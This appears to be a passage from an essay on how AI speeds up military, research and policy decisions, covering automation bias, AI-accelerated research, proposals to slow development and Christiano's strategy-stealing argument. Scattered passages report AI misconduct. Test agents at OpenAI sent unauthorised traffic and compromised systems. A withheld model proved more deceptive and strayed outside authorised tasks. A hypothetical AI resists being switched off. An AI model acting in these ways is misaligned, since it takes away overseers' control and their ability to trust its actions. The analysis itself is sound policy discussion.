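*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how a chatbot's mistake spread through the U.S. military. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.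 Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation, but one of CNN's four sources said the report "almost started a war".

The chatbot seems to have tried to answer the question and got the facts wrong, which even an intent-aligned AI can do. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it disobeyed anyone. The analyst's second use of AI may have done more damage than the first, because readers who would check a chatbot's answer in a chat window may assume an analyst has already checked it when it appears in the military's usual format. Petrov and the American officers of 1980 could check their false alarms against separate sensors, but people who received the report on the ship may not have known that its main claim came from a chatbot.

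Misplaced trust explains this case better than speed does. Cargo ships typically travel at about 25 kilometres an hour, so the ship would have moved about 25 kilometres if the military had spent an hour checking the evidence. That might have mattered if the ship had been about to enter an Iranian port, but CNN did not say where it was heading. The officials who stopped the operation found time to check while aircraft were in the air, and they could have made the same check before takeoff.

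This kind of mistake predates AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs the Hoover Institution's crisis games, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who do not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about the source. CNN found that the American military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-produced information. A rule requiring every such claim to carry a label and a link to the original evidence would take little time to follow and would show readers what to check first.

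### Lavender's 20-second approvals

Israel's use of an AI system called Lavender in Gaza is an earlier example of very short human reviews of targets. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported, from interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the magazine, the army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputed the account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

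The officer also spoke of handling dozens of targets a day. Fifty approvals would take about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, and a little over four hours at five minutes each, which is long but feasible in a working day. So the number of approvals alone did not force officers to decide in 20 seconds, although they had other work and described pressure from above to produce more targets. The army had apparently decided that Lavender was accurate enough to act on without much checking. At a 10% error rate, about five of those 50 people would have been wrongly identified, and checking that a target was male would have caught only the women among them.

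### Maven's first uses in Syria and Somalia

Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. If AI targeting were safer in the same way, civilian deaths per strike should fall after its introduction. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, looked for such an effect in Maven's early years and found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The military introduced Maven's image recognition in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, and civilian harm increased.

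The study cannot show that Maven caused the increase, because the military has not said which strikes used it. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which alone could have raised the number of deaths. But the findings put the burden of proof on anyone who says AI has already made strikes safer.

AI can create an urgent decision, as it did during the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was watching his compound in Syria when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm workers driving home, but the American military rejected his claim.

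Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside. The raid was about 300 metres away, which a car at 40 kilometres an hour covers in 27 seconds. Unlike the officers who approved the Minab target, this commander may have had no time to find out more.

### Experiments on automation bias and time pressure

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine over contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed 3% of those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it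 about 65% of the time.

In a 2024 study of a military version of the problem, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Many of the more than 100,000 people who use Maven probably know only a little about how it works.

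Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) tested whether time pressure makes this worse. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without time pressure. The AI's advice improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it did seem to make them more serious, because the experts relied more heavily on the bad advice.

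Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School, let people consult a chatbot while solving reasoning puzzles, and secretly controlled whether it gave correct answers. Their three experiments, published in January 2026, had 1,372 participants. In the first, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when they were wrong. The second added a time limit, and people still followed the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this habit "cognitive surrender", and Defense One (2026) cites their work as a warning for intelligence analysts.

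In each of these experiments, people followed bad advice from a machine even when nobody was rushing them, so longer reviews would help only partly. Many of the students in the flight simulator did not use the correct answer even though they already had it in front of them. None of these volunteers was choosing targets in a war, however, and a trained officer with lives at stake may be more careful.

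### Whether faster processing leaves more time to judge

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift huge amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. If software does the searching and sorting, officers should have more time for the questions that need judgement.

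This is possible, but it depends on what commanders do with the time. A hypothetical staff that can work 1,000 hours a day and needs ten hours for each target, nine to gather information and one to judge it, can handle 100 targets a day. If AI cuts the gathering to six minutes, the staff could still handle 100 targets and spend nearly ten hours judging each, or it could spend an hour judging each, as before, and handle about 900. If one approved target in 500 is a mistake, handling 900 would raise mistaken strikes from one every five days to almost two a day, even with the same care taken over each target.

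In Iran, the US mostly used the time AI saved to hit more targets. It brought in extra analysts to vet them, but three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who set up Project Maven, told the newspaper that a faster war needs checks to catch mistakes before they kill civilians. In the case of the Chinese ship, AI saved an analyst the work of writing a report, but nobody used the time saved to verify the report before it went out.

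AI could do some of the checking too. Software that compared old and new pictures of Minab might well have noticed the wall, and Albergotti's sources say the military had such software and would normally have used it if a reviewer had seen something odd. It would be better to run it on every old entry, whether or not a reviewer is suspicious. The software would still make mistakes. In 2024 figures reported by Military Times, Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts about 84%. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a check that only flags entries for a person can be useful even if it raises many false alarms.

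Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. The war so far does not support another argument that could be made for a fast campaign, that it saves lives overall by ending the war sooner. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He said targeting systems produce as many valuable targets as possible but do not assess whether hitting more of them will win the war. Leaders could have spent weeks on that question before 28 February, since they chose the date themselves.

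## AI research that outpaces the institutions governing it

Legislators usually have months or years to write a law on AI, far longer than the officers who approved strikes in Iran had. But AI may improve so much in that time that the law comes too late to shape the systems it covers. The legislature is no slower than it used to be, but it has to decide sooner because researchers, with more and more help from AI, are moving faster.

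### The twentieth century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI that can do research could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The US starts the Manhattan Project and drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. Thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours instead of 13 days, and Kennedy's six days of private discussion shrink to about 14 hours.

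If technology advances ten times faster, people won't be able to think, talk or learn ten times faster to match, and elections will still be held on a fixed schedule. The problem is this mismatch, since if people sped up by the same amount, history would follow the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century in which technology advances at its usual rate but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

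They think such fast progress could bring enormous benefits, especially in medicine, and don't argue that it would be worse overall than slow progress. But they worry that it would force people to make many decisions that are hard to reverse, such as who controls the most powerful AI, whether AI systems have rights and who owns resources in space. Institutions normally learn such things by trial and error. American stock exchanges took 24 years to get from their first circuit breakers to the present rules. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, it would make 240 years of ordinary progress while regulators learned a similar lesson.

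### Why research might speed up so much

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that human research effort, the total useful thinking people put into research, grows by less than 5% a year. In early 2025, they estimated that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many equally able AI researchers each year as the year before.

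Suppose AI research effort has just caught up with that of human researchers, and each contributes 100 units. A year later, humans contribute 104 units and AI contributes 2,500. Total effort has grown 13-fold, compared with 4% growth for human effort alone.

Progress would speed up less than 13-fold because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate some of one another's efforts. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or almost 10 million-fold over the decade.

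The margin is so wide that the exact growth rate hardly matters, so the argument depends mainly on three premises. AI must become as good as people at almost all the thinking that research involves, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider fairly likely within 20 years. AI research effort must then keep growing quickly, and the extra thinking must lead to new technology.

AI might also speed up its own improvement by writing better AI software, which then writes even better software. For this to keep accelerating, every doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance. If the first AI researchers double the performance of their successors, but those successors manage only a 1.5-fold improvement, the acceleration soon fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a lasting acceleration at about even, but their conservative scenario does not depend on it.

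### Experiments that cannot be hurried

The easiest premise to doubt is that more thinking will produce more technology. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients, AI that designs drugs a hundred times faster cuts the total from ten years to just over eight. Further increases in AI labour would save almost no time, because doctors still have to give patients the drug and observe its effects.

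MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress, so they raise their estimate of how much effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress into a decade. The new estimate is 10,000-fold, which growth of 2.5-fold a year would nearly reach over the decade. They also expect AI to design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Finally, they argue that slow fields need not hold back fast ones. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance so far that the average across fields still came to a century of progress, even if drug trials took as long as ever.

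That reply depends on how one weighs progress in different fields. Vaccines, tractors and power stations changed people's lives over the last century, as did theorems, so a decade with a century's progress in mathematics but only ten ordinary years of progress in medicine would feel very different from that century. "A century in a decade" may well overstate what most people would notice.

Lawmakers could find uneven progress harder to handle than a uniform speed-up. A discovery in a fast-moving field such as software or cryptography can threaten the public at once, while the response may depend on slower work, such as replacing equipment or passing a law. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes a similar problem inside AI companies. Safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because an AI system may hide its misbehaviour, so Chan and colleagues warn that automated research could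 improve capability before safety.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on released and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

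METR's estimate comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. It may drop because the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress are too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

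METR's tentative guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress should subpoena the company. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which build better ones again.)

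A doubling of overall progress implies a much bigger change in the work of individual researchers. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly through better software and partly through larger training runs. Suppose software used to supply 60 of every 100 points of progress and computing power supplied the other 40. If total progress doubles to 200 while computing power still supplies 40, software has to supply 160, about 2.7 times as much as before.

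Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiments)

A company needs 2.7<sup>2</sup>, or about seven, times as much labour to get 2.7 times the progress from the same number of experiments. The requirement rises as researchers use up the easy improvements, and Cotra roughly guesses that it has now reached ten times as much. Anthropic staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra compares this to living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

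The calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. If progress has sped up 1.4-fold instead of twofold, the same steps give less than three times the labour. Even then, the company's researchers would do almost three days' work for every day a regulator spends following it.

The METR findings also weaken one argument for slower progress. Some economists expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to cancel most of the gain from extra labour. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling driven by labour rules out the strongest version of this view, though a shortage could still slow research later. He finds the evidence much more convincing on how soon AI will automate AI research than on whether progress will then keep accelerating. But even if it doesn't, he expects automation to make progress two or three times faster, and he thinks society is not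 ready even for that.

### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's own capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, beat the trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to extra computing power and organisational investment.

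A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported on 29 November. Both statements could be true. AI may have become much more useful in the meantime, or it may be doing work that people used to do but not yet raising the overall pace. Google DeepMind may also be getting less out of AI than Anthropic is, which would fit METR's lower figure for the industry as a whole.

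Research also requires judgement, and models remain weaker at that. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can train a model on mathematics or code by checking its answers automatically, but they may wait months to learn whether it chose a good research direction. If models stay poor at such choices, people will remain the slowest part of research and will limit how fast it progresses.

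### How far AI moves during a year of lawmaking

METR also tracks the *time horizon* of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. An earlier METR estimate was seven months. If the time horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

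2<sup>t/d</sup>

| Time that passes | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-day review | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| An 11-week investigation, like METR's | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| A 12-month legislative process | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

Public models can now manage tasks of up to about 27 hours. A legislature might decide to require safety tests for any model that reaches 100 hours, and give itself 12 months to pass the law. At the slower rate, models reach 100 hours after 13 months, so the law passes just in time. At the faster rate, they reach it in less than seven months, and companies have five months to release such models before the law applies. To do as well as it would have at the slower rate, the legislature would have to finish in about six months.

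The evidence that legislators rely on also goes out of date. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers take 19% longer to finish their tasks. A year later, METR (2026) thought that the tools were probably saving programmers time, but it could no longer measure the effect well because it had cut the pay for taking part from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. By then, a committee that had opened an inquiry with the first result would have been relying on sound evidence about tools that programmers had since replaced.

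The trend may not last. Earlier in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on a training method that had driven recent gains. The slowdown had not happened by November. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a tenfold longer time horizon does not make a model ten times as dangerous or useful.

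A legislature could cope better by writing the goal into law and letting an agency revise the 100-hour figure every month. Like other forms of advance authorisation, this has the drawback that fewer people deliberate over the later decisions. But AI changes little during a 30-day review, even at the faster rate, so the agency would at least be making rules for the models that companies had at the time.

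### Company thresholds

Four measures could slow AI or at least delay its release, and they differ in who can use them and whom they bind.

| Measure | Who can trigger it | Does it bind rivals? | What it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress | Anthropic | No | Nothing directly |
| Withholding a model | Its developer | No | Release |
| US government access before release | The government and the developer together | Only those that take part | Release, by up to 30 days |
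| A coordinated slowdown | Governments, or developers acting together | Everyone who joins | Development |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects two years of ordinary progress in one year, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

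*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the wording of three versions of Anthropic's filing. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Eight days after that, it announced that it had met the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not. If it had crossed by then, almost four months passed before the announcement, long enough for time horizons to double at METR's latest rate.

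A test score shows how good a model is now, but researchers did the work behind it months earlier, so a company that waits for the scores will always act late. Counting expected progress helps reduce this delay. But outsiders cannot check an unpublished forecast, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems, and improve its security and testing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company has committed to pursue these goals whatever its competitors do. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. A stock exchange with a comparable rule would respond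 to a 7% fall by watching trades more closely, without halting them.

Closer monitoring could give people more time to decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in May 2026, OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents they were testing, but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. By then the agents had compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. If the engineers had understood the first signs when they appeared, OpenAI would have had up to two more months to respond.

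### Withheld releases and government review

OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

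This shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay when its own tests go badly. The decision protected the public from one model, but it didn't bind rivals or stop research, and the model's successor came out soon afterwards. A company that withholds a model can generally still use it internally, including to help build the next one.

Withholding models may even leave legislators with less time, because legislators mostly see what companies release. If companies kept their best systems private for a year, the public debate would start a year late. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had hardly sped up apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only after METR included Anthropic's internal models.

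In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement has become a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In the same month as the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

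If government reviewers need 20 of the 30 days to run tests and five to write up the results, officials have five days to decide what to do. That may be enough when the tests already exist and the question is familiar, such as whether a model can help someone make a known weapon. But a 30-day review is much too short for an investigation like METR's, which took 77 days. The developer can also keep training its next model during the review, and developers abroad don't have to take part.

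### Slowing every developer at once

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can catch up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.

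Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include required risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limit would apply to development, unlike a 30-day review.

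Anthropic will not slow down alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's October filing as saying that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI. Aster and Birch's directors faced the same choice when each had to decide whether to read the survey first. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that investors have paid for speed, and cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August.

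If the leading AI companies slow down while their rivals keep up their pace, the most time they can give institutions is the length of their lead, however gently they slow down. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead and halve their pace. After 12 months they have made six months' progress and the rivals have caught up, so the most advanced AI in the world is six months behind where it would otherwise have been. If the leaders stop completely, the rivals catch up after six months, and the delay is again six months. The delay would be longer if the rivals mainly copied the leaders, since the rivals would then slow down too.

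A slowdown can gain more than that only if rivals join it. Amodei thinks a worldwide agreement is unlikely, and that democracies will slow down only as far as they can without losing their lead over China. An agreement would also need inspections. Training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are easier to find than new software in a drone, but inspectors might miss a discovery that let a company train an equally good model on far fewer chips.

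Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. The leading company has an obvious interest in a rule that keeps companies in their current positions, which is a good reason for someone else to write the rule, even if the rule is a good one.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that, as a first step, a company could publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one, even if its rivals do not. If a company finished a new model every six weeks and a proper check took 11 weeks, its checkers would always be reporting on a model that it had already replaced. A government could later use the same figures to require a company to wait whenever building became faster than checking.

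### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI development could delay treatments that save lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a new treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would mean 50,000 more deaths. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that scientists could keep using existing models, and that where trials take up most of the time, a more capable model would not make the treatment arrive much sooner. But some treatments may need a model that nobody has built yet, and more people would die if a slowdown delayed those.

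People may also waste the extra time, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did before the bank failed. After a six-month pause with no agreed purpose, people could easily still be having the same arguments as before. Governments could reduce this risk by deciding beforehand what the time is for, such as finishing a particular set of safety tests or passing a particular law.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that much of this work can start before any pause. For instance, governments could begin to design laws on the rights of digital beings, or make sure that no single country holds all the essential data centres and chip factories. They could also remove rules that stop officials from using AI tools, which might help institutions act faster. This early work would help even if nobody agreed to slow down.

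Some sceptics would prefer legislators to wait until they understand AI better. Hurried lawmakers can do damage, and Chan and colleagues warn of overly broad or unenforceable restrictions on AI. But this risk is partly an argument for slowing AI research, since lawmakers have more reason to rush if they expect it to overtake them within months.

A pause could also end with a jump in the size of training runs. If companies stopped training larger models for a year while chip makers kept producing chips, the companies would restart with far more computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. Orders similarly build up during a trading halt, which is why exchanges reopen with an auction. Developers could restart in stages, with a limit on how much larger each new training run may be.

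### Pausing coding agents before important choices

Software teams face a small version of this problem every day. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speed (how much software a team produces in a given time) from pace (how that speed varies over time). An agent can work very fast for most of a project and still stop before a choice that would be hard to undo.

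In their example, an agent picks an outside component for a program, then builds and tests everything else around it. A developer who reviews the finished work may dislike the choice but find that most of the program now depends on it. If the agent had paused earlier, the developer could have changed the component easily, though a pause that comes too early may leave the developer with too little information to judge.

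Whether an agent should pause to check with a developer depends on how likely the developer is to reject its choice and how much rework a late rejection would cause. If the developer would reject one choice in five, and each late rejection means ten hours of rework, checking first saves two hours on average, which justifies a half-hour pause. If the developer would reject only one choice in 50, checking saves 12 minutes on average, less than the pause takes, so the agent should carry on.

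Reichel and colleagues have not tested this yet. They reviewed 20 articles and papers on why people slow down software development, most of them from outside academic research. They plan to compare pauses before important choices with continuous monitoring and with review afterwards. Until someone makes that comparison, it is unclear how often developers would use a pause to think rather than just click "approve".

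Older writing on slow software mostly assumed that people wrote the code themselves, so they could reconsider while they typed. AI agents can finish the code before anyone has thought about whether it is a good idea. Slow research has similarly given legislators time to learn about a technology during the years scientists spent developing it, without anyone having to arrange a delay.

Governments could let most AI research run at full speed and require a pause only at high-stakes choices. For example, a company might have to stop and consult an outside body before putting AI in charge of training its next model. A mistake at that point could be very hard to correct, because later models would inherit it and fewer people would understand how the company had built them. The rule would delay a company much less than a general slowdown, so rivals might be more willing to accept it. They would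 still have to agree on what counts as putting AI in charge, and a company could hand over the work one small task at a time without ever reaching an obvious place to stop.

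## Letting AI compete while people deliberate

Slowing AI research works only if enough rivals take part. In 2021, Paul Christiano proposed letting the competition continue at full speed, with AI systems doing the competing while people think.

### How decoupling works

In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob want different things from the future and compete for influence over it by making money, building infrastructure, running political campaigns and perhaps fighting wars. They could compete now and think later, but competing for years would change them both. People under pressure to win tend to adopt whatever beliefs help them win, and to rely on whichever AI is available first.

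With intent-aligned AI, Alice could instead tell a system to earn money for her, keep her safe and save what it gains. Bob could do the same. After ten years of reading, arguing and changing her mind, Alice would tell her AI what to do with her fortune. Christiano calls this decoupling deliberation from competition, because the outcome of her thinking would no longer depend on how hard she had to compete in the meantime. Birch's AI would separate the two on a small scale if it bought the copper mine at once and left the director free to sell it later.

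Christiano treats a pause, in which people finish deliberating before they start to compete, as a special case of decoupling. A complete pause is hard to arrange, since Alice and Bob would have to stop not only any fighting but also any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Alice can start decoupling without Bob's consent, but she needs an AI that competes about as well as his.

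### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano had described the idea behind this two years earlier, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans with aligned AI could use an equivalent one to gain about as much *flexible influence*. Flexible influence is influence they can decide how to use later.

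The usual example of an unaligned AI is one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It would first have to earn money, build factories and defend them. An AI working for Alice could do all of that too and put the money in her account. If humans control 99% of the world's resources and the paperclip AI controls 1%, the humans could split into 99 groups with 1% each, and each group could do as well as the AI. Humans would then keep about 99% of the influence, even before agreeing how to use it.

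The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in certain symmetrical games can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could use the same strategy. Alice's AI would look for good plans in the same way as a rival does, rather than wait to see the rival's plan and copy it.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, but considers it close enough to the truth to be useful. He worries most that people may not learn to build aligned AI, in which case Alice would have no aligned AI to delegate to. Several of the other failures would give an advantage to whoever spends less time thinking.

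People have to stay alive to finish deliberating. The paperclip AI could threaten to release an engineered plague, and Alice's AI could make no equivalent threat because the paperclip AI has no body. Rivals may also be reckless. If Alice's AI spends a year testing a dangerous technology and a rival skips the tests, the rival gains a year's lead. Christiano thinks recklessness matters less, because destroying the world by accident is much harder than doing it on purpose.

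Some strategies work only for whoever uses them first. One critic compared Christiano's position to that of a gunfighter who plans to copy his opponent's strategy of shooting first. Christiano answers that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority. But the majority has to notice the danger in time, which brings back the time pressure that decoupling was supposed to remove.

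People also want to spend some of their money. If humans control 99% of resources but invest only a tenth of them in future influence, and the paperclip AI invests everything, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which the majority could partly recover by taxing savers.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so an AI that always leaves a share to humans falls further behind one that keeps everything. Suppose two AIs start equal and double what they keep each year, but Alice's AI first gives her a tenth of its resources. After 20 years, it has 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, as much as its rival. Penalties on AIs that leave humans nothing could cancel their advantage if the penalties are at least as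 large as the share that aligned AIs give up. Alice could also reduce her AI's disadvantage by taking a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed share, because that amount would soon be a tiny part of the AI's growing resources.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, doubts that an AI can both defer to its user and compete with AIs that defer to nobody. People misjudge which resources will matter and fail to understand complicated strategies. An AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also act on those mistakes, and rival AIs will exploit them.

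In the discussion below *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano replied that Alice would leave the choice of strategy to her AI. She would tell it to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than to start a car company because she has heard they are profitable.

Dai pointed out that Christiano had earlier described a much narrower kind of deferential AI, such as one that schedules an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He compared Alice to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. She may know her opponent is building a better position but can do nothing about it except let her own AI choose every move.

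Christiano then explained that he meant the preferences Alice would have after reflection, which her AI would have to estimate. This answers the chess problem, but Dai noted that an AI might conclude that Alice would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and then resist when she tries to switch it off. Such an AI would no longer be corrigible in the ordinary sense. Christiano accepted that people might want to insist on corrigibility anyway, as a precaution.

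Neither of them settled how much that precaution would reduce competitiveness. An AI that waits for Alice to decide is limited by her speed, and one that acts on an estimate of her wishes is only as safe as that estimate is accurate. The estimate may also get worse over time, because new technology keeps raising questions that Alice has never considered. Her AI may have to interrupt her deliberation to ask about them.

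### What Alice can delegate

Suppose Alice and Bob lead rival countries, and each wants ten years to consult the public about the long-term future. Alice can safely delegate a choice to her AI if she can still reverse its effects after the ten years. She has to make the other choices beforehand or forbid the AI to make them.

| | Her AI can handle | Alice has to decide first, or forbid |
|---|---|---|
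| War | Shooting down drones, repairing networks | Starting a war, bombing a city, giving up territory |
| Commitments | Agreements she can leave at a month's notice | Permanent treaties, automatic threats |
| Resources | Earning money, buying assets she can resell | Using up a resource, dividing up space for good |

War is hard to delegate completely because defence may not be enough. If Alice's AI only intercepts attacks and Bob's AI still destroys one of her factories every week, she loses 520 factories in ten years. If her AI strikes back, it may kill people, which she cannot undo later. Before the ten years begin, Alice therefore has to decide how far her AI may retaliate, even though this is one of the moral questions she wanted time to think about.

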